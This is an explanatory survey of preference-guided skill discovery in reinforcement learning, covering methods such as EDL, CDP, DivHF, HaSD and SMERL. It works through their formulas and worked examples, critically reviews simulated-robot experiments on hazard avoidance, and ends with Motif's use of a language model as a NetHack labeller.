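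Their alternative, EDL, separates finding states from dividing them among skills. It writes the mutual information of DIAYN the other way round:

I(S; Z) = H(S) − H(S|Z)

The value is the same, but H(S) now measures how widely the agent's states are spread, and H(S|Z) measures how uncertain the state remains once the skill is known. EDL has three stages:

- **Explore.** The program gathers a sample of states, ideally spread evenly over everything the agent can reach. The sample can come from an exploring agent, from a dataset or, in a simulator, from an oracle that supplies valid states. It then stays fixed, which makes H(S) a constant.
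- **Discover.** A neural network called a VQ-VAE sorts the sampled states into groups. Its encoder gives each state one of N codes, and its decoder, q(s|z), predicts the state from the code alone. The decoder can predict well only if each code stands for a compact group of similar states, so each value of z acquires its own patch of the environment.
- **Learn.** The policy trains on the reward r = log q(s|z), which is highest at the centre of the patch that belongs to its z.

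Campos and colleagues model q as a bell curve, so the reward falls with the square of the distance from the centre. If the curve has a standard deviation of 1, the reward is 0.5 lower at 1 unit from the centre than at the centre itself, and 12.5 lower at 5 units. This rewards the policy for travelling towards places it has never been, provided that the exploration stage reached them. However, the formula measures distance in a straight line, even through walls. In the maze with narrow gaps, policies tended to get stuck where the reward was locally high, and the researchers needed another technique to get them out.

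One of their experiments used a similar idea before CDP. They gave the discovery stage only states from the right-hand side of a tree-shaped maze, and the agent devoted all its skills to that side. They had to specify the area by hand, whereas CDP estimates it from comparisons.

### Exploring towards a target

CDP's exploration comes from state marginal matching (SMM), which Lee, Eysenbach and colleagues (2019) proposed in *Efficient Exploration via State Marginal Matching*. The designer chooses a target distribution p*(s), which sets how often the agent should be in each state. A second model estimates ρ(s), how often it actually is there. The reward is

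r(s) = log p*(s) − log ρ(s)

Suppose the target for some area is 10% of the agent's time. If the agent spends 2% of its time there, the reward is log(0.10/0.02) = 1.61. If it spends 30%, the reward is −1.10. A uniform target leads the agent to visit all areas equally often. When SMM trains several skills, it adds DIAYN's reward so that each skill covers a different part of the target.

Lee and colleagues noted that a roboticist could give dangerous states low probability in the target distribution, and that this distribution could be learned from human preference data. CDP takes the second approach. Campos and colleagues successfully used SMM to explore simple mazes in EDL's first stage, but it failed in the maze with narrow gaps, where they used an oracle instead.

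### The CDP loop

EDL finishes exploring before it assigns any skills. CDP interleaves the two, because the preferred region is unknown at the start and the agent may not have reached it yet. The program repeats four steps:

1. The labeller compares pairs of segments, and the reward model r̂ trains on the answers with the Bradley–Terry loss.
2. The program rescales r̂ to lie between 0 and 1. It marks a stored state as preferred if r̂(s) ≥ β, where β is a threshold that the user sets.
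3. The VQ-VAE trains on the preferred states alone, which gives each skill a patch of the preferred region.
4. The policy explores, and its new experience supplies the next segments to compare.

The exploration reward has three terms:

r = r̂(s) − log ρ_z(s) + log q(s|z)

The preference reward r̂(s) draws the agent to states the labeller seems to like. The term −log ρ_z(s) pushes each skill away from states it already visits often. The last term draws each skill towards its own area. These areas all lie in or near the preferred region because the decoder trained only on preferred states. After exploration, CDP trains the final skills as EDL does, on log q(s|z) alone.

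A "region" here is any set of states. For a point moving around a room, it is an area of floor. For the simulated cheetah, whose state includes velocities, it could be a range of speeds.

Comparisons leave the zero and scale of r̂ partly arbitrary, so step 2 rescales the rewards to give β a fixed range. But this makes the threshold relative to what the agent has found so far. Suppose the program maps the lowest reward to 0 and the highest to 1, and rewards so far run from −2 to 6. A state with a reward of 3 then has a rescaled value of 5/8 = 0.63, and is preferred if β is 0.5. If the agent later discovers a state with a reward of 14, the first state's value drops to 5/16 = 0.31 and it leaves the preferred region, although the labeller's opinion of it has not changed. The best state so far also always counts as preferred, even if the labeller would reject everything the agent has done. A high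 β therefore does not ensure that states in the preferred region are safe, because they may only be less bad than the others.

The first two terms alone would not confine the agent to the preferred region. They are SMM's reward with r̂(s) in place of log p*(s), which makes the target distribution proportional to exp(r̂(s)). If r̂ enters the sum on its 0-to-1 scale, an agent that matched this target perfectly would visit the best states only e ≈ 2.7 times as often as equally accessible states with the worst scores. In that case, most of the incentive to stay in the preferred region must come from the patches.

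Hussonnois and colleagues also argue that the loop requires fewer comparisons, because the agent gathers more segments from highly rated areas and the labeller's answers then refine the model there. This is plausible, but none of their experiments varies the number of comparisons.

### Tests in an empty room

The first experiments use a square room with no obstacles. The agent starts in the middle, moves for 100 steps and observes only its two coordinates. A simulated labeller prefers positions close to a goal in the top right corner.

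In the first test, the researchers assumed that exploration had already covered the whole room and that the reward was known perfectly. EDL spread its skills evenly across the room, while CDP sent all of its skills to the top right corner. This confirms that CDP places skills in the right region when it is given that region. The test is weak evidence about learning from people, since it involves no learned reward and no exploration. The EDL experiment with the right-hand side of the maze is similar in this respect.

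The second test removed both assumptions. It compared three explorers:

- SMM without any preference information;
- SMM with the learned preference reward in place of its target, but with the usual diversity term;
- CDP, which also assigns its skills to patches of the preferred region.

CDP obtained the highest average return under the labeller's true reward. It visited more states in the top right corner, particularly late in training, while the other two explorers spread their visits more evenly. The researchers concede that the comparison with plain SMM is unfair, because plain SMM is given no information about the corner. Comparing CDP with the second explorer is more useful, since both use a learned preference reward, and the result suggests that assigning skills to preferred regions helps.

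Average return is an incomplete measure, though, because an agent whose skills all went straight to the goal and stayed there would score very well despite having no diversity. The open room also lacks the narrow gaps where SMM failed in the EDL experiments, so it remains unclear whether CDP can find a preferred region that is hard to reach.

### Letting the reward model define diversity

Assigning skills to patches of the state space works in a room because positions far apart look different to a person. It works less well for a robot, because skills with different joint angles can look much the same, as DIAYN's poses on the Ant do.

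The usual remedy is for an engineer to choose the features in which skills should differ, such as forward speed. CDP instead takes them from the reward model, which one can write as two functions, one after the other:

r̂(s) = h(f(s))

Here f is every layer of the network except the last, and h is the output layer. The output layer receives only f(s), the activations of the last hidden layer, so f(s) must contain all the information the model uses to predict the labeller's choices. CDP trains its decoder on f(s) instead of s, and calls f(s) the preferred latent representation. Two states now count as different to the extent that their activations differ. This requires no additional comparisons, because the reward model already exists.

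The researchers tested the idea on a cheetah whose usual reward they multiplied by −1, so that the simulated labeller preferred running backwards. When the decoder used the full state, the agent learned no relevant skills. When it used the last hidden layer, the agent learned to move backwards at a range of speeds, similar to what it learned when the researchers specified velocity by hand. In the empty room, where the plain coordinates already worked, the hidden layer produced comparable but noisier paths.

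Hussonnois and colleagues also varied β in the same two environments. In the room, skills were scattered far from the goal at low β and gathered around it at high β. On the cheetah, a low β gave skills that covered only short distances, which are easier to learn, and a high β gave skills that went further. The variance in speed between skills was largest at β = 0.5 and small at low and high β. Lowering β to loosen the restriction did not always increase diversity, because many of the additional skills barely moved. They suggest 0.5 for users who want an even spread and a higher value for users who care more about the task. The threshold depends on how the rescaled rewards are distributed, so 0.5 is unlikely to be the best choice everywhere.

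The cheetah experiment also reveals a drawback of the method. The simulated labeller prefers more backward movement, so it treats a slow skill as a worse version of a fast one. The reward model need not preserve differences that don't affect preferences. If a person is equally happy with a trot and a bound, the hidden layer may represent them almost identically, and CDP would then gain little by learning both. Yet those are the differences one would want in a varied set of acceptable skills. In *Leveraging Human Feedback for Semantically-Relevant Skill Discovery*, Hussonnois, Karimpanal and Rana (2026) make a related criticism of preference-based methods, including their own, writing that the resulting skills are often aligned but all of one type, such as various ways of running forward.

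### Asking people what counts as different

In *A Toolkit for Encouraging Safe Diversity in Skill Discovery* (2023), Hussonnois suggests it may be more practical to learn diversity objectives from people than to keep inventing new ones. Wang, Xue and colleagues (2025) do this in *Diversity from Human Feedback*, which first appeared in October 2023. In their method, DivHF, the labeller sees three behaviours and says which two are most alike and which two are most different, but never which is better.

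The researchers chose three behaviours because with only two, the labeller would have to rate their similarity numerically, and with many, the judgement would take longer. The two answers also rank all three pairs by similarity, since the remaining pair must fall in between.

A neural network, the behaviour descriptor, reads the recording of each behaviour and outputs a short list of numbers, d. Training adjusts it so that similar behaviours get similar lists. The loss uses the Bradley–Terry formula, with similarities in place of rewards. If the labeller says that behaviours 1 and 2 are the most alike and 1 and 3 the most different, the model should give a high value to

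P = exp(λ·sim(d₁, d₂)) / [exp(λ·sim(d₁, d₂)) + exp(λ·sim(d₁, d₃))]

Here sim is cosine similarity, which runs from −1 to 1, and λ sets how strongly a difference in similarity affects P. If the similarities are 0.8 and 0.3, P is 0.62 with λ = 1 and 0.92 with λ = 5.

Wang and colleagues tested DivHF on four simulated robots. They wanted a collection of walking policies that use the robot's feet in different proportions, so that a damaged robot could switch to a gait that spares the broken leg. A simulated labeller answered 25,000 triples, judging similarity by the fraction of time each foot touched the ground. The learned descriptor then guided MAP-Elites, an evolutionary algorithm. MAP-Elites divides the space of behaviours into cells, keeps the best policy found for each cell and varies the kept policies to create new candidates.

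The table compares DivHF with an autoencoder, a network that learns to compress recordings without any human judgement. The first two columns of results show the share of test triples for which the descriptor correctly identified both the most similar and the most different pair. Guessing would get both right 16.7% of the time. The last two columns show the QD-Score, which is the total quality of the policies across all the cells of the true foot-contact space. It is given as a percentage of the score MAP-Elites reached with the true foot-contact measure.

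| Robot | Triples correct, autoencoder | Triples correct, DivHF | QD-Score, autoencoder | QD-Score, DivHF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 17.1% | 56.3% | 29% | 33% |
| Walker2D | 24.6% | 65.5% | 30% | 50% |
| Ant | 36.5% | 71.9% | 3% | 35% |
| Humanoid | 25.1% | 31.2% | 40% | 48% |

On the cheetah, the autoencoder was no better than guessing, which supports the view that the largest variations in the data need not be the ones a person cares about. DivHF did better on all four robots but reached at most half of the true measure's score. Higher accuracy also did not guarantee a better collection. A version of DivHF with a different loss and a simpler network judged only 34.7% of the cheetah triples correctly but reached 54% of the true measure's score.

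The number of judgements required is a serious obstacle. One person judging 900 triples an hour would need 28 hours for 25,000 triples, and each triple requires two answers. Wang and colleagues found that using too few queries can reduce accuracy, and they list the large number of queries as a limitation.

DivHF also collects all of its judgements before the search begins. Ding, Zhang and colleagues (*Quality Diversity through Human Feedback*, 2023) tested whether it is better to keep collecting them during the search. In their method, QDHF, a labeller sees a reference behaviour and chooses which of two others is more like it. QDHF collects judgements on new solutions as the search finds them and uses these to update its measure of diversity. On a simulated robot arm with a simulated labeller, the final collection had a QD-Score of 56.4, compared with 31.8 for a version that learned only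 from random solutions at the start and 74.8 for one that used the true measure. In a maze, the updated measure helped the search find more solutions overall (42.0 against 35.6), but the final collection was no better (22.5 against 23.7).

Wang and colleagues report that DivHF outperforms QDHF on average, but their comparison uses only QDHF's loss function and omits the continued updating that is QDHF's main advantage in the arm experiment.

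CDP uses a labeller's feedback about which states are good to infer which differences matter, whereas DivHF gets the differences that matter from its labeller and uses a hand-written score to judge which policies are good. A DivHF labeller could say that a roll and a run are very different, and the algorithm would then try to keep both, even if the labeller never wanted the robot to roll.

### An approved destination by an unapproved route

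CDP can reward a skill for taking a dangerous route to a preferred state, and more comparisons would not fix this. Its preferred region is a set of states, and each skill learns to reach one part of it. The reward for the final skills, log q(s|z), depends only on how close the agent is to the centre of its part. If a hazard lies between the starting point and that part, the agent earns more by crossing the hazard than by going around it, because it arrives sooner.

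If the labeller has objected to the hazard many times, r̂ is low there and the program excludes those states from the preferred region, but this only prevents them from becoming destinations. The preference reward discourages the agent from entering the hazard during exploration, but the final stage of training drops that term.

In an experiment in their later paper on HaSD, Hussonnois and colleagues found that CDP reached safe goals by unaligned routes. They illustrate the problem with a humanoid robot that has to deliver a glass of water and can bring it to the right place while carrying it on its back.

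## Adding a preference reward to skill discovery: HaSD

Whereas CDP's final stage rewards a skill only for nearing its destination, Human-aligned Skill Discovery (HaSD), which Hussonnois and colleagues published in 2025, scores every step of the route. It adds a preference reward, weighted by α, to LSD's reward for moving in the direction of z:

r = α · r̂(s, a) + (φ(s′) − φ(s)) · z

Crossing a hazard now lowers the agent's reward at the moment it crosses, even if the skill ends somewhere safe.

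The researchers start from two separate goals: high mutual information between states and skills, and a high probability that the agent's behaviour satisfies the labeller's preferences. The weighted sum is a practical way to pursue both. *COLLIE* (Luan, Mu and colleagues, 2026) treats such a sum as the typical form of guided skill discovery, but its own method multiplies the exploration reward by a guidance score.

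The reward model in HaSD does not receive z, so it scores all skills by the same standard. If the labeller prefers clips of the robot going north, the preference reward favours going north for every skill, including those whose z points south, so the exploration reward has to keep the skills distinct.

### The training loop

HaSD's Algorithm 1 repeats four steps:

1. **Act.** The program draws a random z, runs an episode with it and stores the episode in a buffer.
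2. **Ask.** If a labelling session is due, the program draws pairs of segments at random from the buffer. The labeller compares them, and the reward model r̂ trains on the answers.
3. **Update φ.** The program adjusts φ as LSD does, within the same limit on distances.
4. **Update the policy.** The program trains the policy on stored steps, using the combined reward.

The last step uses SAC, the learning algorithm in PEBBLE, with an addition called truncated quantile critics. Ordinary SAC estimates the average return that will follow an action. With this addition, three networks each predict 25 values that describe the spread of possible returns, and the program discards the highest predictions because learned estimates of return tend to be too high.

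α starts at 0, so the agent explores without guidance at first, for the same reason as in PEBBLE's pre-training. After a set number of steps, labelling starts and α jumps to its working value (0.2 in all the HaSD experiments).

### When a detour pays

An invented example shows what α does. An agent has ten steps, and its z points straight across a hazard. Going straight earns an exploration reward of 1 per step, or 10 in total, but two of the steps are in the hazard. A detour avoids the hazard but earns an exploration reward of only 7, because some of its steps go sideways. The reward model gives each step in the hazard a preference reward of −3 and each safe step 0.

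| α | Straight ahead (10 − 6α) | Detour |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10.0 | 7.0 |
| 0.2 | 8.8 | 7.0 |
| 0.5 | 7.0 | 7.0 |
| 1 | 4.0 | 7.0 |

The agent takes the detour only if α exceeds 0.5. At α = 0.2 it crosses the hazard, even though the reward model correctly scores the hazard as bad.

The threshold depends on the reward model's scale. If the model had scored the two steps −10 each, the detour would be better at any α above 0.15, so 0.2 would be enough. The threshold also depends on the hazard's shape. If the hazard were so wide that the detour earned only 3, α would have to exceed 1.17. With the same α, an agent can therefore avoid some hazards in a room and cross others, because going around loses more reward in some directions.

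The exploration rewards in an episode add up to the total displacement along z, so a detour reduces them only slightly if the agent has time to complete it and still get just as far. Suppose a wall stops the agent after 10 units, and the agent reaches it in 10 steps by the direct route or 14 by the detour. Without discounting, both routes earn 10. With HaSD's discount factor of 0.99, the direct route earns about 9.56 and the detour about 9.38, and an α of just over 0.03 makes the detour better. Avoiding hazards may therefore be easier to learn in a small walled room than on open ground, where every sideways step reduces how far the agent gets.

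### Making α an input

A user can't easily know the right α in advance, and trying several values would require a new training run and new labels for each. Different users may also want different compromises. Hussonnois and colleagues therefore trained a second version, α-HaSD, whose policy π(a|s, z, α) takes α as an input. In step 1 of the loop, the program draws z and also picks α from 0, 0.1, 0.2, 0.5 and 1 with equal probability. All five values share one reward model because the labeller's preferences don't depend on α. After training, the user sets α and can change it without more labels.

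In a simulated room with hazards, the skills at α = 0 resembled those of LSD and ignored the hazards. As α rose, the skills avoided the hazards more and covered less of the room. The policy worked at values of α between those it had trained on, such as 0.4, but failed at values outside the range. A user who finds the skills at α = 1 too risky therefore cannot get safer ones by setting α to 2. In the wide-hazard example, the threshold for the detour is 1.17, so no value in the trained range would produce it.

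The training range also has a cost at its lower end. On average one episode in five has α = 0, and in those episodes the agent practises skills with no regard for the labeller's preferences. This is harmless in a simulator, but a real robot would have to keep practising unguided behaviour in order to offer the full range. (Negative values are worse still. They reward what the labeller dislikes, and the researchers warn against using them.)

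### SMERL: diversity only for good behaviour

The main baseline in the HaSD experiments is SMERL, which Kumar, Kumar and colleagues (2020) introduced in *One Solution is Not All You Need* to make robots more robust. An agent that has learned only the shortest path through a forest fails if a tree falls across it, so SMERL learns several ways of performing one task. When the environment changes, it tries each skill once and keeps the best. Kumar and colleagues tested it with obstacles, forces applied to a joint and failed motors.

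SMERL's reward for a step is

r = r_task + w · 1[R ≥ R* − ε] · r_div

Here r_div is DIAYN's reward for being distinguishable and w is its weight. R is the skill's return on the task, R* is the best possible return and ε is the shortfall the user tolerates. The bracketed term is 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise, so a skill gets no reward for being distinguishable until its return is within ε of R*. To estimate R*, Kumar and colleagues first train an ordinary SAC agent on the task and take the highest return it achieves.

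If the preference reward is used as the task reward in the invented example, the best return is 0, for never entering the hazard. With ε = 1, going straight ahead has a return of −6, so it fails the test and gets no reward for its 10 units of travel. The detour passes and gets 7w, so it scores higher for any positive w. SMERL's rule is stricter than HaSD's, but it requires knowing what return is near-best. A skill that falls just short also gets no reward for being different from the others.

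Hussonnois and colleagues tested two versions of SMERL, one with the labeller's true reward as its task reward and one with a reward learned from comparisons. They write that they built the competing methods on LSD wherever possible.

### Four hazards in a round room

The first test environment, Nav2D, is a round room with walls and four fixed hazards. The agent starts in the centre, observes only its two coordinates and moves for 75 steps. A simulated labeller compares segments of 25 steps according to this reward per step:

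distance from the start + length of the last step − 1 if in a hazard

The researchers trained each method with five random seeds and sampled 2,000 skills from the trained policies. They measured coverage, the number of 0.1 × 0.1 squares that at least one skill entered, and alignment, the skills' average score under the labeller's true reward. They normalised both measures.

LSD covered the whole room and ignored the hazards. HaSD avoided them and still covered the safe areas well. Both versions of SMERL were slightly better aligned than HaSD but covered much less of the room. CDP reached safe goals by unaligned routes in this experiment, and overall DIAYN and CDP did worse than the other methods. The results of α-HaSD lay on or close to the Pareto front, the set of results that no other result beats on one measure without doing worse on the other.

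HaSD achieves a good compromise between coverage and alignment but is not the best on both, and both measures need careful interpretation. Coverage counts squares inside hazards, so LSD gets credit for entering them, and a perfectly safe set of skills could not cover everything. Alignment doesn't measure only safety, because the labeller's reward for distance can outweigh its penalty for hazards. For example, if one clip spends three steps in a hazard but is on average 0.2 units further from the centre than the other, it scores 25 × 0.2 − 3 = 2 points more, leaving aside step lengths, so the labeller would prefer it.

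The preference reward also largely overlaps with the exploration reward, because both encourage travelling. They conflict only where a hazard is in the way. A labeller who wanted the robot to stay close to home would provide a harder test of combining them.

### Using the skills to reach goals

Hussonnois and colleagues tested whether the skills were useful by training a second policy, a meta-controller, to reach random goals in the same room by choosing among the skills. They first retrained the skills with random starting positions so that they would work anywhere in the room. The meta-controller was rewarded only for reaching the goal and had no information about hazards. Starting points and goals were always in safe areas. The table gives averages over 1,000 goals and nine seeds, with the cost incurred in hazardous areas.

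| Skills from | Goals reached | Cost | Rank for goals + rank for cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| HaSD | 98.5% ± 1.0 | 6.7 ± 0.5 | 2 + 2 = 4 |
| LSD | 99.5% ± 0.6 | 12.0 ± 0.3 | 1 + 4 = 5 |
| SMERL with preferences | 68.9% ± 4.1 | 3.9 ± 1.2 | 4 + 1 = 5 |
| SMERL with the true reward | 75.6% ± 4.0 | 9.5 ± 2.0 | 3 + 3 = 6 |
| DIAYN | 23.9% ± 3.3 | 23.9 ± 7.2 | 5 + 5 = 10 |

Compared with LSD, HaSD reduced the cost by 44% and reached only one percentage point fewer goals. This is the strongest result in the paper because the meta-controller had no separate incentive to avoid hazards, so any hazard avoidance came from the skills.

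The meta-controller chose a new skill at every step, so it never had to follow one skill for a whole route. The experiment therefore shows that individual steps still reflect some of the labeller's preferences when the meta-controller combines them in a new order, but it provides less evidence about whether complete skills do.

The ranking favours HaSD partly because it ignores the size of the differences. On goals, HaSD's one-point loss to LSD counts as much as SMERL's 23-point loss to HaSD. A user who cared mainly about hazards might prefer SMERL with preferences, whose cost was 42% below HaSD's, even though it missed nearly a third of the goals.

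Oddly, SMERL incurred more than twice the cost in the table with the labeller's true reward as with a reward learned from comparisons. Hussonnois and colleagues do not explain this. The learned reward may have penalised hazards more heavily relative to distance than the true reward did. This is possible because the scale of a reward learned from comparisons is arbitrary.

### A weight does not set a limit

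HaSD's remaining cost of 6.7 is to be expected, because the method adds rewards together. The sum weighs hazards against distance but doesn't limit how often the agent may enter a hazard. If crossing a hazard gains more reward for distance than it loses in penalty, the optimal behavior is to cross.

Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien (2025), in *Position*, object to handling firm requirements in deep learning in general by adding a penalty with a fixed weight. The user wants a particular level, such as no more than one step in the hazard, but can set only the weight. Finding the weight that produces that level may take many training runs. Lowering the weight also relaxes the requirement, which can be mistaken for routine tuning.

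Sometimes no weight works. If the example had a third route that cut through the corner of the hazard, earning 8 and spending one step inside, a user who allows one hazardous step would want it, because it earns more than the detour. Its total is 8 − 3α, which beats going straight ahead (10 − 6α) only if α is above 0.67, and beats the detour (7) only if α is below 0.33. No α satisfies both conditions, so the agent never takes the route. Ramirez and colleagues prove the same for a small mathematical problem, in which every weight leads to a solution that either breaks the limit or satisfies it with a worse result than necessary.

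They recommend stating the limit and solving the constrained problem directly instead. One way is to adjust the weight during training, raising it when the agent exceeds the limit and lowering it when the agent is under the limit. HaSD already uses this technique to enforce the limit on φ, but it keeps the weight on the preference reward fixed.

Applying the technique to the preference reward would take more information than comparisons provide. A limit needs a fixed reference point, such as the zero in "total cost no greater than zero", and comparisons don't determine where the zero of r̂ lies. The labeller would also have to say which clips are unacceptable, not only which are better.

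Methods that do enforce limits start from a defined cost. *From Tabula Rasa to Emergent Abilities* (2025) describes URSA, which learns skills on real robots. URSA trains a network to predict each skill's future safety cost and requires that prediction to stay at or below zero. Hussonnois and colleagues object that an earlier method, safety-aware skill discovery, makes users define the safety constraints in advance, so it can't cover dangers they didn't foresee. A labeller who watches training can react to a new danger, but in HaSD their feedback changes only one term of the summed reward.

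Stating a limit doesn't guarantee that it will be met either. Ramirez and colleagues concede that constrained problems can be hard to solve and that a limit satisfied in training may be violated on new data. They also accept weighted sums for soft preferences. HaSD's approach is reasonable if the labeller would merely like the robot to run instead of roll, but it is a poor fit for hazards that could destroy the robot.

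### Five robots

The next experiments used five robots in Safety Gymnasium, a set of simulated environments for research on safe reinforcement learning. The robots, from easiest to hardest to control, were a point, a car, a racecar, a four-legged robot called Doggo and an Ant. Each run took 24 hours for the first three robots and 72 hours for the other two.

In the Hazard-Room, the robot starts in the middle of a square room with four hazards and moves for 200 steps. It can drive through the walls. The labeller's reward is the distance from the start, minus 100 for each step in a hazard and 10 for passing through a wall. These penalties are much larger than in Nav2D, where the labeller subtracted only 1.

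The robots also sense the hazards with simulated lidar, which measures distances to objects. The lidar readings disrupted LSD, whose skills barely moved the robots or differed from one another. Hussonnois and colleagues therefore excluded the readings from φ's input. This was a sensible fix, but it required someone to know which inputs should count towards diversity.

For the point and the racecar, the results resembled those in Nav2D. LSD had high coverage and low alignment, HaSD balanced the two better, and α-HaSD offered a range of trade-offs between them. The researchers ran SMERL with preferences only on the point, where it was highly aligned but covered very little.

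On the car, Doggo and the Ant, LSD failed to learn useful skills. It covered little of the room and incurred little cost, because a robot that hardly moves seldom meets a hazard. HaSD uses the same exploration reward, which also failed to drive exploration on these robots, so HaSD relied mostly on the preference reward. That reward could teach the robot to travel because the simulated labeller happened to favour distance from the starting point. A labeller who judged only safety would have had no reason to mark down a robot that stayed still. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about combining the two rewards on these three of the five robots, because the exploration reward hardly worked on them.

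### Preferences about something other than safety

In the Push-Room, the labeller wants the robot to push a box as far as possible from where it started. The robot begins in a corner, the box is in the centre, and an episode lasts 400 steps. Coverage here counts the squares the box has occupied, not those the robot has. With each of the five robots, HaSD moved the box over more of the room than LSD did.

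In this task, the comparisons instead directed the robot to an object that the labeller cared about, and the exploration reward could then vary what the robot did with it. But LSD had no information about the box's importance, so HaSD's win is unsurprising. An agent trained on the preference reward alone, or SMERL with preferences, would have been a more informative baseline, but the researchers report neither for this task.

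Two further experiments in the round room used preferences that conflict with free exploration. In one, the labeller wanted the agent to travel far but only towards the north-east, and HaSD learned skills that covered only that part of the room. In the other, the labeller wanted L-shaped paths, and the learned skills produced roughly L-shaped ones. The second result illustrates the advantage of scoring steps rather than destinations, because an L-shaped path and a straight one can end in the same place.

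HaSD can learn a preference only if the state contains whatever the labeller is reacting to. The reward model scores one step at a time, and it can't tell from a single position whether the agent has just turned. For the L-shaped preference, the researchers therefore had to add the agent's recent positions to the state, for both the reward model and the policy.

A labeller may also want several distinct kinds of behaviour at once. In a later paper on a method called SRSD, Hussonnois and colleagues extended HaSD to handle several kinds of preference and gave this version 1,400 labels. In one test, the agent had to reach between 2 and 16 sectors of a round room, and HaSD's coverage of the wanted sectors became much worse once there were four or more. HaSD did better on standard simulated robots, each with four tasks such as running or walking. Its results there were close to SRSD's when the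 researchers tested a random skill or the best of a sample, and SRSD had a statistically clear lead only after further training on each task.

### How many labels HaSD needs

In Nav2D, the researchers tested HaSD with feedback budgets of 40, 400 and 1,400 comparisons and with an unlimited budget. HaSD became less aligned as the budget shrank. With 40 comparisons, it was no better aligned than LSD, which uses none, because the reward model had learned too little to change the skills noticeably.

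Having few preference labels hurt SMERL with preferences more than it hurt HaSD. Hussonnois and colleagues attribute this to SMERL maximising the task reward first, even though that reward is poorly estimated. If the reward model is wrong, SMERL may reward diversity in the wrong skills and not in the right ones. HaSD's exploration reward doesn't depend on the labels, so with a poor reward model HaSD keeps exploring but behaves more like LSD, whose exploration isn't guided by preferences.

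The researchers evaluated α-HaSD by hypervolume, which summarizes a range of trade-offs between coverage and alignment in one number. It is the area that the results enclose on a plot of coverage against alignment, so it is large when some results have high coverage, others have high alignment, and those in between have fairly high values of both. With fewer comparisons, hypervolume fell and varied more between runs. Even with 40 comparisons, α-HaSD produced a range of alignment values.

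A program made all of these comparisons. The researchers tested human feedback only in Nav2D, where they made 1,400 comparisons themselves in an hour, or one every 2.6 seconds. To work that fast, they looked at still images of the agent's path instead of video. Still images are enough in Nav2D, where the agent is a point in a room and only its path matters, but they would not show whether a cheetah was running or rolling.

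The researchers also did not label while the agent was training. The procedure had three stages:

1. They took segments from earlier α-HaSD runs and compared random pairs.
2. They trained a reward model on the 1,400 answers.
3. They used that model as a simulated labeller in a new α-HaSD run, which learned its own reward model from the first one's answers.

The new run's hypervolume was similar to that of a run guided by the true reward, and the researchers attributed the difference largely to noise from this indirect procedure. The result suggests that quick human judgements are informative enough to teach α-HaSD where the hazards are. But the clips came from agents that had already trained on earlier runs, so the labellers saw the kinds of behaviour that appear late in training. In a first run on a new robot, there would be no such clips, and people would have to judge whatever the agent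 could do so far. The test therefore doesn't show how well HaSD works when a person gives feedback during training.

### When the labels arrive

The paper's abstract claims that "alignment is maintained throughout the skill discovery process", which removes the inefficiency of exploring unaligned skills. The paper's settings allow a check on this claim. In Nav2D, labelling begins at step 30,000 and has ten sessions, 12,000 steps apart, so the last is at step 30,000 + 9 × 12,000 = 138,000. Training continues to step 1,000,000. By the same calculation, labelling in Safety Gymnasium ends even earlier relative to the length of training.

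| | Nav2D | Point, car, racecar | Doggo, Ant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length of training (steps) | 1,000,000 | 5,000,000 | 10,000,000 |
| First labelling session | 30,000 | 150,000 | 150,000 |
| Last labelling session | 138,000 | 600,000 | 600,000 |
| Share of training completed by the last session | 13.8% | 12% | 6% |
| Comparisons in all ten sessions | 1,280 | 2,800 | 2,800 |

These settings may not describe every run. According to the paper, the budget was unlimited unless otherwise stated, but ten sessions of 128 comparisons come to 1,280, fewer than the largest limited budget. Some runs presumably had more or larger sessions.

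If the settings are right, the claim holds only in a weak sense. The preference reward remains part of the agent's reward until training ends. But the labeller sees nothing from the last 86% of training in Nav2D, or the last 94% for the Ant, and so cannot correct the reward model if the agent finds something new. Hussonnois and colleagues also expect preferences to evolve as the agent discovers more varied skills, which would require people to keep watching.

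How much this matters depends on the environment. By step 138,000 in Nav2D, the agent has completed 1,840 episodes in a small room whose hazards never move, so the comparisons have probably covered most of the situations it can encounter. But if the Ant needs around 10 million steps to learn to move well, the clips from its first 600,000 steps will mostly show clumsy movement, and the reward model will have to extrapolate to later behavior. Christiano and colleagues found that agents did badly when all the comparisons came from the start of training. HaSD spreads its sessions out more than that, but it may have a milder form of the same problem with the harder robots.

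The agent trains without guidance for the first 30,000 steps in Nav2D (400 episodes) and the first 150,000 in the Hazard-Room (750 episodes). It explores hazards freely during this phase, although the labeller needs to see some of those visits.

The paper also doesn't measure the inefficiency that HaSD is meant to remove. Its results describe finished skills, not how often the agent entered hazards or how many steps it spent on unwanted behaviour while learning. The researchers didn't test a version of LSD whose finished skills were filtered using the same number of judgements, so the experiments cannot show whether using the judgements to guide training works better than using them to select skills at the end.

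## Replacing the human judge with a foundation model: Motif and FoG

Most of the HaSD experiments used a simulated labeller, which works only if someone has already written a reward function for it. A foundation model can also replace the human judge, without needing such a function. Foundation models are large neural networks trained on broad collections of human text or images, so their outputs reflect a good deal of what people know about useful and dangerous behaviour. Motif uses one to compare pairs of events, and FoG uses one to score single states.

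### Half a million comparisons without a person

Klissarov, D'Oro and colleagues (2023), in *Motif*, used a language model as the labeller for NetHack, a video game in which the player explores a randomly generated dungeon, fights monsters and collects items. On 10% to 20% of screens the game displays a short message, such as "The door opens." or "You kill the newt!" Motif treats these messages as captions and works in three stages:

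1. **Compare.** The researchers saved screens from agents at many stages of training on the game's score. They gave Llama 2, a language model from Meta, the messages from two screens at a time. The prompt told it to write down what it knew about NetHack, analyse both messages, and then choose the one that suggested better play, or neither.
2. **Fit.** A reward model r̂ trained on the answers for 500,000 pairs, using the Bradley–Terry loss with single messages in place of segments.
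3. **Train.** A new agent learned to play from the reward model's output, with or without the game's own reward.

At 900 comparisons an hour, one person would need about 556 hours, or 14 weeks of full-time work, to judge as many pairs.

Klissarov and colleagues call the result an intrinsic reward, but it is a preference reward whose labeller happens to be a language model. The exploration comes from a change that the program makes before the agent receives it:

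r(m) = r̂(m) / N(m)³ if r̂(m) is at or above the median, and 0 otherwise

Here m is a message and N(m) is the number of times it has appeared in the current episode. A message worth 1.6 the first time earns 0.2 the second time and 0.06 the third, so the agent has to keep finding new events. Without this division, the agent got stuck in loops, because the reward encouraged it to interact with weapons and armour but it had no actions for doing so.

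The cut-off at the median reduces noise from mistaken answers, but it also removes the penalties. For example, the reward model gave some of its lowest values to messages about the agent kicking its own kitten, and those messages earn 0 after the cut-off.

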